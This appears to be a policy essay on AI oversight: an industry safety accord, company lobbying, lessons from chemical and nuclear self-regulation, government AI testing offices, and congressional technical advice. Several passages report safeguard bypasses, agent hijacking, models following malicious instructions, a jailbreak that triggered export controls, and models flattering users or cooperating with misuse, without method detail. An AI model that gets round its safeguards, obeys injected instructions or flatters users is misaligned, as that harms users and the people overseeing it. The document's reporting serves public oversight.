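| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for those controls in place and hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

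The White House wrote that the companies "will aim" to hold the January meeting. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), thought the 3 December meeting gave the agreement more weight. But each deadline covers a first step that requires little of the companies. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor that has not yet examined anything. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is no date for finishing an audit. The same article, which relays Semafor's reporting, adds that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

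Anthropic and OpenAI have named outside evaluators, but Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX do not appear to have done so by early December. Even Anthropic and OpenAI may not have an auditor in the Accord's sense. ITPro reported that OpenAI presents its four agreements as support for its Accord commitments, but none of the four organisations is responsible for assessing OpenAI's controls as a whole. METR's work at Anthropic is broader and probably comes closest.

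### What companies ask for and what they lobby for

Companies can easily call for oversight in public, so those calls are worth comparing with what the same companies asked lawmakers to change. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law that included severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and conditions on sales to government. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that the blueprint's most important requirements, though presented as a list of duties, depend on prerequisites that it leaves out. A company could sincerely support audits on those terms and still not be audited for years.

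The record before then is mixed. Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for a licensing agency and independent audits. A month later TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep its general-purpose models out of the AI Act's high-risk category. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier AI. In March 2025, when no such law was close to passing in Congress, OpenAI asked the White House to shield companies from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

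In 2026 OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, which includes an override of state laws. Brockman, who signed the Accord for the company, also donated to Leading the Future.

OpenAI has usually favoured rules that did not yet exist over rules about to take effect, though it could defend its record as a consistent preference for one set of national rules rather than fifty sets of state rules. Anthropic's record is less one-sided. It asked California to remove the parts of SB 1047 that would have let the state act before a disaster, then told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It later endorsed SB 53, which does not require audits.

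### Chemicals and nuclear power

Two American industries responded to disasters by promising to police themselves, with different results. The chemical industry created Responsible Care after the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. From the end of the 1980s, every member of the industry's main trade association had to adopt the programme's principles and its codes on matters such as pollution and emergency response. Members assessed their own progress. The association could expel companies, but in the programme's first decade it expelled none for failing to follow the codes.

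*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used federal data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare the facilities of companies in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with those of other chemical companies. Membership did not speed up reductions in emissions, and members seem to have improved more slowly. Dirtier companies were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from the label. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) later estimated that participants' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. The trade association that ran the programme added outside certification in the 2000s.

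The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. The political scientist Joseph Rees described how it worked in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a title that refers to the utilities' belief that one more accident anywhere could close every American reactor. INPO sent teams, including experienced staff from other utilities, to each plant for about two weeks and graded the plant from 1 to 5. Its president announced the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, where a poor grade was humiliating.

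Shame was not always enough to make a utility improve. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect on its owner, Philadelphia Electric. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then sent the board a scathing assessment, and the company's top two executives left. The NRC also had its own inspectors at each plant, so a utility that ignored INPO could expect the government to find the same faults.

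American reactors had far fewer unexpected shutdowns in the 1990s than in 1980. Rees gives INPO much of the credit, but the NRC tightened its rules in the same years, and there is no comparison case of the industry without INPO. Inspections also missed some problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's lid.

| Condition | Responsible Care, 1990s | Nuclear industry | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
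|---|---|---|---|
| Peer inspection | None; members assessed themselves | Regular visits by teams with staff from other utilities | One exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Sanctions | Expulsion possible but not used | Poor grades before fellow executives; pressure on boards | None in the Accord |
| Insurance | Not tied to the codes | Industry insurer took INPO grades into account | Insurers mostly holding back |
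| Regulator behind it | Ordinary pollution law, with no link to the codes | NRC could shut a plant | No federal power to halt a model on safety grounds |
| Rivalry | Competing companies | Mostly local monopolies | Close competitors |

The AI industry has tried peer inspection once, in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI acknowledged that Anthropic's tests had found room for improvement in its models, including how readily they cooperated with misuse and how much they flattered users. The two companies later came close to an agreement to stress-test each other's AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Peer inspection is harder for them than for nuclear utilities, which did not compete for customers and could show one another their control rooms without losing sales.

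No regulator backs the Accord as the NRC backed INPO. Trump's Super Intelligence Force has told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but it has not explained what the consequences would be (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). California's lawsuit against OpenAI is a more concrete threat, though a court may take years to decide it. The suspension orders in the FRONTIER Act would come closest to the NRC's power.

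Two cases cannot show which condition mattered most, and the industries differed in other ways. But Peach Bottom suggests that peer inspection depended on the regulator once a company was willing to be embarrassed. The Gujarat experiment suggests something similar.

INPO also kept its reports secret, which made utilities more willing to talk frankly. The public could tolerate this partly because the NRC did its own inspections. AI evaluators have no such regulator to take an alarming finding to. That is why METR and Transluce work so hard for the right to publish, and why a redaction harms the public more in AI than it did in nuclear power.

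## Whether governments will create evaluation bodies with lasting independence

The United States has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, but since 2023 it, Britain and the European Union have each set up an office that can test AI models, so some governments do have a reason to create such bodies. It is less clear whether any government will let its testers find and report things it would prefer to keep quiet. To do that, the testers would need a legal right to see models, funding that lasts beyond the next budget, and freedom from political orders.

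### Three offices

Britain moved first, when Rishi Sunak's government set up a £100 million taskforce in spring 2023. The government turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, when it hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The Biden administration announced an American institute the same week. The European Commission created its AI Office in early 2024 to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

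| | UK AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £66 million a year, by its own 2025 account | $10 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | A small team with no permanent head | More than 125 in 2025, many working on funding and policy |
| Access to models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | By law, since August 2026 |
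| Power over a release | None | None | The Commission can restrict or recall a model and fine its developer |
| Publication | Regular, by choice | Mostly methods since June 2026 | Mostly rules and guidance |

AISI has published the most about what models can do. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models. The testers got past the safeguards of every system they examined, taking about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The share of apprentice-level hacking tasks that models could complete had risen from around one in ten to half in under two years.

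CAISI has also found serious faults. In 2025 its researchers showed that an attacker could hijack OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent about half the time by combining several weaknesses. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, and CAISI then described it publicly. In September of that year, CAISI found that agents built on the most secure model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on American models. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

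The AI Office has the strongest powers and the shortest record of testing. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models itself, request source code and order a company to withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to a dangerous model. But the Office hires contractors for some of its technical testing, and its best-known work so far is the code of practice for developers.

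### How the White House took charge of testing

The American institute has had three names in three years. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* describes that change as a shift of emphasis from safety to innovation. The latest name followed a presidential order on terminology. The law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out that the order changed no statute.

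The center also lost two leaders in quick succession. The administration pushed out Collin Burns after four days in April 2026 because of his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The head of NIST is now also the center's acting director, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

Fall's short tenure coincided with a change in what the White House wanted from testing. It had promised to leave AI companies alone, but now it wanted to see their models early. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026).

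Officials drafted an executive order that would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before release to outside partners. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but cancelled hours beforehand, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a version that cut the period to 30 days, though some in the industry had asked for 14. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and concluded that the industry had won a minor victory, since the rest of the order had barely changed.

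The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the review in four steps:

1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
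3. A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies and, if it does, give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

Developers can decline to take part. The order also provides that nothing in this section authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

The order gives CAISI no role, and NIST's director takes part only as the Commerce Secretary's channel for advice. Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer who now works for the security company HackerOne, told Axios that "CAISI's absence is hard to ignore" (*How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*).

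About a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The story, which ran in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed sources. It also reported that the White House had made CAISI remove its May announcement of agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

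In this case, part of the industry wanted a stronger public evaluator, and the resistance came from inside the government, not from the industry. OpenAI had been telling officials that CAISI mattered and should keep its powers, and the same month it publicly called for the center to get more money and responsibilities. A company may well prefer a civilian office it has worked with for two years to an intelligence agency whose standards it cannot read.

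The pause in publishing was supposed to last while the agencies implemented the order. The White House declared the testing framework final on 3 August, but AP reported in November that CAISI's safety reports had not resumed. Some of the center's public work has continued. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the reported halt. In November CAISI asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance about measuring the "uplift" that people get from AI. One of CAISI's partners, the data company Scale AI, published a test of models' risks in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta owns almost half of Scale, which raises a separate question about the partnership's independence.

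CAISI still publishes its methods and at least some findings about Chinese models, but it has apparently stopped publishing safety results on American ones, the results most likely to embarrass the administration or its industry allies. A single assessment of a Chinese model is weak evidence of a deliberate policy, and open-weight models are also easier to discuss because anyone can download them.

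### Export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched both off for all customers.

The government's reason was a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards on Fable, the version of Mythos meant for the public. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had found it. Anthropic replied that the technique was simple and that other companies' public models had similar weaknesses. An independent evaluator could have tested Fable and its rivals in the same way and published the comparison. Without that comparison, outsiders could not tell whether the government had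 stopped a special danger or singled out a company it was already fighting in court.

On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable and future models", according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. In public he said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable.

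During the same weeks, OpenAI initially gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and shared their names with officials beforehand. Sam Altman said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

### Whether this is licensing without a statute

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system, though he accepts that no single step would amount to one. The government now decides which models need review, who gets them early and when the public can have them, and it has shown what can happen to a company that displeases it. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government acted against Anthropic, and got permission for a broad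 launch on 8 July.

Conner worries mainly about abuse. He says the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic one, or delay a company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Neither has happened. He also thinks a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to grant that power for limited periods, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

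The administration responds that participation is voluntary. When Trump signed the order, the White House wrote that "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", saying that would chill free speech and innovation. The administration can also cite the order's clause disclaiming licensing. That clause limits only one section of the order and doesn't affect export law, so Conner exaggerates in calling the controls a contradiction of the order. The controls were based on a statute, but Congress wrote it to keep sensitive goods out of foreign hands and gave Commerce no standards for judging when an American chatbot is safe to release.

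Whether a scheme is voluntary depends on what happens to a company that declines. If an export ban would cost a developer five times as much as a 30-day wait, the developer will submit to the review if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of a ban by more than 20 percentage points. After June, a developer could reasonably believe that, even if no official ever made a threat. On the day of the signing, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute had told O'Brien that the order was a step in the right direction, but that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" it against companies such as Anthropic.

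The White House has still not published the rules of its voluntary AI testing framework. In August, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the administration had not disclosed when companies would start using them. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

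Some details of the review have leaked. Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), a conservative outlet's summary of Axios reporting, describes a review that covers closed models and exempts open-weight ones. If that is right, the review misses models that nobody can recall once people have downloaded them.

### What a security motive pays for

In an example with invented numbers, testing a new model costs a government 2 and gives its security agencies a warning worth 10. The government will test without waiting for someone else to fund it, because it receives the benefit itself. Publishing the result would be worth another 15 to hospitals, customers and other developers. But the government would lose 3, because critics could use the report to judge its decisions and it would have less power to bargain privately with the company. It therefore tests but doesn't publish,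 which leaves it 8 ahead instead of 5.

This is why the June order could expand testing while weakening CAISI. The security agencies wanted to know what Mythos could do, but they did not need a civilian office to tell everyone else. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report explaining how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. That does not justify hiding how many days the testers had, whether the safeguards failed, or what standard the government applied.

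The Super Intelligence Force has the same emphasis. Clayton's three deputies are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the director of the government's personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, and David Sacks takes part from outside. The force will send its findings to Trump and his chief of staff. Under its charter, it will reportedly consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a requirement would make the government less dependent on what companies volunteer, but the public would learn more only if the government chose to share the reports.

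Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, told AP that the choice of Clayton and the Pentagon official frames model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. Others told AP that moving CAISI's staff closer to the White House could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. That could happen, because Cairncross and Clayton have far more influence with the president than an acting director at NIST does. But the center could lose any money it gained this way if it lost the president's support.

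Britain also has a security motive, but its testers have continued to publish. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name and said the institute would not work on bias or free speech. AISI works closely with the intelligence and defence agencies. It published the trends report ten months after the name change.

The difference may come from how much each government loses by publishing. Most of the companies that AISI tests are American, so a bad result rarely embarrasses a British firm, and a country that builds few frontier models gains influence by producing measurements that others trust. In the example above, Britain might lose 1 by publishing and gain 4 in influence, which would be enough reason to publish. Britain's habit of publishing official science could also explain its behaviour, and we can't tell from one country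 which matters more.

AISI has not yet faced the harder test of contradicting its own government. Ministers want investment from the companies it examines, and in 2025 they signed partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. If AISI found a serious fault in a model that ministers had just bought for public services, it would have to report the fault while being part of the department that made the deal. Kyle said in November 2024 that he would legislate to make the companies' testing agreements binding and to turn the institute into an arm's-length body. Parliament had passed no such law by autumn 2026.

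The European Union's governments had a different motive, which was to control what companies sell in their market. They gave the AI Office a legal right to examine a model without the developer's consent, which Britain and America have not given their testers. This is the best evidence against the claim that no government will create a strong evaluator. But the Office is a department of the Commission, whose leaders also negotiate over trade and want a European AI industry. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the AI Act. A company can challenge a decision it thinks is unfair in the EU's court much more easily than a citizen can make the Office act on a dangerous model they think it has ignored.

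### What would count as independence

A statute matters because a president or minister can rename, shrink or redirect an office that exists only by administrative decision. A fixed term would make it harder to replace the office's director after four days. Multi-year funding would let the office hire people and buy computing power without waiting for each budget. A duty to publish would stop officials from withholding a result.

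CAISI has none of these four features. AISI's funding is partly protected because British spending reviews set departments' budgets for several years, but ministers still decide how much of their department's budget the institute gets. The AI Office has statutory powers, but no fixed-term head and no general duty to publish its evaluations.

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official forecasts of the economy and public finances, has most of these protections. George Osborne set it up as chancellor in 2010, and Parliament put it into law in 2011. A committee of MPs must approve its chair, who serves for five years, and the OBR must publish forecasts at least twice a year, even when they are bad news for the chancellor.

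Osborne had a reason to give up control of the forecasts. He had accused the previous government of bending its own, and he needed lenders to believe his, which they were more likely to do if he could not alter them. The US government could have a similar reason to make its AI testers independent if foreign governments and large customers stopped trusting American assurances. Lutnick's statement that his department had approved Fable would carry more weight if the department's testers had been free to publish a rejection.

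The protections can still fail in the United States. Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau its own statute, a director with a five-year term, and funding from the Federal Reserve that did not depend on annual votes. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled in *Seila Law* that Congress could not protect the director from dismissal. In February 2025 an acting director told staff to stop work and declined the bureau's next payment. The employees' union sued, and courts slowed the closure because the law required the bureau to perform specific tasks.

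Specific duties may protect an American testing office better than a fixed term would. Congress could require CAISI to publish a summary within 60 days of finishing each test, stating the model's name, how much time and access the testers had, and whether the model's safeguards held. Dangerous details could go into a classified annex. If a summary did not appear, members of Congress would know exactly what was missing, unlike when CAISI's reports stopped. The wording of the law would determine whether anyone could sue to obtain the summary.

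A duty to publish would work badly if companies could still refuse testing. Suppose a developer gains 3 from learning about its faults in private and would lose 10 from an embarrassing report, which it thinks is 50% likely. It expects to lose 2, so it keeps its model away from CAISI. The more candid CAISI's reports were, the fewer models it would get to test. Congress would therefore have to grant a right of access along with the duty to publish, and developers and the administration are most likely to resist the right of access.

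The bills now in Congress address only some of this. Representative Obernolte's bill would give CAISI a basis in law, and the FRONTIER Act would put the licensing of private verifiers under an official who serves the president. Democrats have a reason to ask for more, since they will control Congress from January while Trump controls the testers. Trump could veto a bill that limited him, but would find it harder to veto a spending bill that funded CAISI and required it to report. The reporting requirement would expire with the spending bill unless Congress renewed it.

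## Whether legislatures will fund their own technical advice

Requiring CAISI to publish test summaries would help Congress only if some congressional staff could judge them. Suppose CAISI reported that a model completed 15% of a set of hacking tasks, with one attempt at each. An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 80% of the time. An adviser who understands evaluations would ask how many attempts the testers allowed.

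That adviser would also need access. The FRONTIER Act would send much of what companies report to the Department of Commerce, so committee staff would need a right to see the confidential parts and someone who could run the model when a claim is disputed. They would then have to turn their findings into witness questions or a clause in a bill in time for the committee to change the text. Until 1995, Congress had an office that did part of this work.

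### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s, when Congress voted on large scientific programmes, it relied mostly on what it was told by the agencies that wanted to run them. Representative Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, complained that executive agencies left members "outmanned and outgunned", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. In October 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Peter Blair, who wrote a book about the office, says many people saw it as part of Congress's reassertion of its authority against President Nixon.

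A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, set policy for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and appointed its director for up to six years. Committee chairs, the board or the director could start a study. A council of outside experts advised the office. OTA was not supposed to tell Congress what to do. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to about $22 million in 1995. For most of its life Congress capped the staff at 143 or fewer, and contractors did much of the work. The staff and contractors produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

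Grant Tudor's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, in The New Republic, gives two examples of how the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised Congress. In 1980 Congress was considering a bill to make manufacturers put traceable markers in explosives. The manufacturers said the markers would be expensive and useless. OTA found that the markers could help the police but that there were real doubts about their safety and cost, and it set out the options. Congress sided with the manufacturers without having to take their word for it. Three years later the Reagan administration wanted to use lie detectors more widely to find leakers. OTA concluded that the machines could detect stress but not reliably whether lying had caused it, and Congress temporarily blocked the plan.

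The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) took years to earn its standing. By 1977 its first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. Board members had their own aides working inside OTA. Erica Goldman's *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) credits the recovery to the board, which stopped choosing staff and advisory panels, and to John Gibbons, who became director in 1979 and kept out of party fights.

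### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both houses in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, including Congress's own staff. The next year they closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to save $22 million annually, and about 200 people lost their jobs, as the Los Angeles Times' *Congress’ Own ‘Think Tank’ Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995) reported. Representative Ron Packard, who steered the spending bill, praised OTA's staff but said that the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), could do the same work. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, proposed moving most of the analysts to CRS at a cost of $15 million. The Senate's appropriations committee objected that a merger would harm CRS, and Congress closed OTA without transferring its analysts to either agency.

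OTA also had enemies. In 1984 the Pentagon asked it to withdraw a paper that cast doubt on whether President Reagan's missile defence plan, known as Star Wars, would work. OTA refused, and reviewers chosen by Gibbons backed the paper. The conservative Heritage Foundation accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan, and Senator Jesse Helms was still attacking OTA over it in 1988. M. Granger Morgan, an engineer who once worked there, wrote in 1995 that OTA was small and "got lost in the dust" of the rush to downsize. The Center for Study of Responsive Law (2026) reports that he has since added that OTA's visible work on Star Wars got it into trouble.

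Goldman's explanation is that too few members ever used OTA. In a 1990 survey cited by Tudor, half of the congressional staff who answered called OTA "very" useful and none called it "not useful", but an office can please its users and still have few of them. OTA's studies could take 18 months or more, and a member who did not lead a committee could not order one. The Democrats who had chaired the committees, and were OTA's natural users, lost those posts in January 1995. The House did not appoint its members of OTA's board that year. Republicans probably picked OTA out of party resentment, and so few people fought for it because it had few users.

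### Attempts to bring it back

Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created OTA, so it could reopen the office simply by funding it. It came closest in 2019, when the House voted $6 million. The final spending law left the money out, largely because of a review by the National Academy of Public Administration, according to Physics Today (2020). The academy recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and adding a small advisory office. It did not evaluate a revival of OTA, and one panel member, Michael McCord, explained that a Congress that had declined to revive the office for 25 years might not sustain it. Congress's past reluctance thus helped to keep the office closed. Representative Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, questioned whether the academy should have considered the politics at all, according to his website (2019).

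Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, has introduced bills to revive the office since 2019. His latest, H.R. 10946, dates from 29 October 2026, and its sponsors include Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the bill to put CAISI into law. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* describes several fixes to the old design. Any member could ask for technical help without the board's approval and would get an answer within 14 days. The board would have to balance formal studies between the parties as far as practicable, and the director would publish yearly figures on whose requests the office had completed.

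FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* reports that the bill names no sum of money and that the most recent request is $6 million. At $250,000 a person, that would pay for 24 people. If each of the 535 members of Congress asked two questions a year, each employee would have to answer almost one a week before starting on any longer study. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, puts the cost of a modern equivalent at nearer $100 million. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January.

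The old law forbids OTA to run laboratories or test facilities, so unless Congress changed that, the office would have to rely on tests by CAISI or private evaluators. But executive agencies must give OTA information when it asks, and its board can subpoena documents by majority vote, which takes seven of twelve votes and so would require support from both parties. With that majority, the board could demand a company's test records or the reports that CAISI stopped publishing, although secrecy rules might still limit what it received.

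### What Congress uses instead

GAO, Congress's auditor, took over part of OTA's role from 2002, beginning with a study of biometric checks at the border. By April 2020 it had completed 16 technology assessments. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100. The team writes both long reports and two-page explainers, and has assessed generative AI. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but no replacement for OTA.

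GAO as a whole is shrinking. Its acting head, Orice Williams Brown, told a House subcommittee that even with the increase she was requesting, GAO would have 10% fewer staff than at the end of fiscal 2024 (*Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). A year earlier GAO had asked for $933 million, according to MeriTalk, but Congress gave it $812 million, the same as the year before.

In 2025 House lawmakers tried to cut the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) funding nearly in half and to bar it from suing for the release of money that the administration was withholding, according to ArcaMax. The attempt failed and was unrelated to AI, but the cuts would probably have affected GAO's technology team too. A technical advice team inside a large agency is harder to abolish on its own than the Office of Technology Assessment was, but it can lose funding when lawmakers target the agency for other reasons.

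| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Main help on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, 1995 | $22 million (about $45 million today) | About 200 | Long studies with policy options |
| GAO, fiscal 2026 | $812 million for the whole agency | About 3,350, with more than 100 on the technology team | Assessments, explainers and briefings |
| CRS, fiscal 2019 | $125 million for the whole service | 543 | Reports and confidential answers to members |
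| Proposed Congressional Office of Technology | None in the bill; $6 million last requested | Not set | Answers within 14 days, and longer studies |

CRS answers members' questions quickly and confidentially, but it has little experience writing long assessments like OTA's. Congress has also lost many of the staff who would read an evaluation before a hearing. Between 1985 and the late 2010s it cut CRS's staff by 29% and GAO's by 41%, according to R Street's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018), and House committees lost half their staff.

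Outside organizations fill some of the gap. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation trains conservative staff and co-sponsors a network that takes senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. State legislatures, which took up more than 1,300 AI bills this year, also use outside experts. In California, a science council places researchers with doctorates in legislative offices for a year.

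Whoever pays for a fellow may influence which problems the office notices. Horizon has relied heavily on Coefficient Giving, Watney's employer, which has long been concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. In 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia helped pay for a group of AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed in congressional offices. Even when fellows do nothing improper, a committee will hear less about other problems if most of the advisers it can get for free worry about extinction, or if most come from the industry. Fellows also usually leave after a year or two, so they raise the same risk of capture as experts on loan from companies. Kosar thinks the fellowships do good, but asks why Congress relies on the private sector for people it could hire itself.

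Companies supply advice as well. The Federation of American Scientists campaigns for a new OTA, and in its *I Want My OTA* (2026), Kate Kohn says AI companies' lobbyists are circulating draft bills. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google together spent about $48 million on lobbying in 2025, a little more than OTA's last full budget in today's money. Tudor goes further than Kohn in thinking that Congress has plenty of advice but lacks people who can tell which of it is true.

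AI models could do some of this sorting. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that they could let Congress query large technical records cheaply. An adviser might use one to find every mention of an unfinished test in a developer's 300-page safety report. But the committee would often be using a product of the companies it oversees, so it would still need someone who can check the answers.

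### Why members don't pay for it

Industry is harder to blame for Congress's failure to hire its own advisers than for the lack of auditors. Congress would benefit from the advice and controls the money, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) at its old size would cost about 13 cents per American. Kosar points out that legislators can make their support agencies whatever size they like. But voters often assume that Congress already has too many staff, so a member who argues for more can lose votes and is unlikely to gain any. Members can also leave the work to their colleagues, since one member's effort to fund the office would help all 535.

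Party leaders have a further reason to hesitate, because an office's findings can contradict them in public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the office's advice improves the majority's bills by 7 points a year, but the public contradictions harm its leaders by 9. The majority loses 2 points overall, while the minority gains 5 from studies it requests on the majority's plans. A party that expects to be in the minority more than about 29% of the time should then want the office. If the minority cannot get its studies done, it gains nothing, and neither party ever benefits overall.

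OTA was closer to the second case. A committee's senior minority member could request a study only through the chair. The Republicans who closed OTA had spent forty years in the House minority and had seen it work mainly for Democratic chairs. Takano's bill would let every member ask for help and would count requests by party, which makes it more attractive to whichever party expects to be in the minority.

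Nothing in Congress stopped when OTA closed. The Congressional Budget Office, created two years after OTA, is also small and often contradicts party leaders, but the law requires its cost estimates for most bills that committees approve. Abolishing it would therefore disrupt the budget process. A technical office would be harder to cut if committees had to attach a short note from it to any AI bill, explaining what existing tests could and could not show. Members would have to accept the small delay this would cause.

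From January, Democrats will control Congress while Trump controls CAISI, which gives them a motive to fund their own technical advice, similar to the one Congress had when it created OTA in 1972. Caputo also explains that the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended Congress's ability to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. An office that only advises Congress, under a director whom legislators appoint, should be outside his control. But divided government does not guarantee support. In 1995 a Republican Congress closed OTA under a Democratic president because it cared more about cutting its own staff.

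### Parliaments that kept their offices

Several European parliaments have had technical advisers since the 1980s or early 1990s. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology began in 1989, funded by donations. Parliament took over the funding a few years later and made the office permanent in 2001. MPs, peers and outside experts sit on its board. It is known for briefings of about four pages that any member can read before a debate, and it takes on doctoral students with fellowships from research councils and learned societies. The European Parliament has a panel of its own members that commissions studies from outside researchers, and in 2019 it added a centre for AI.

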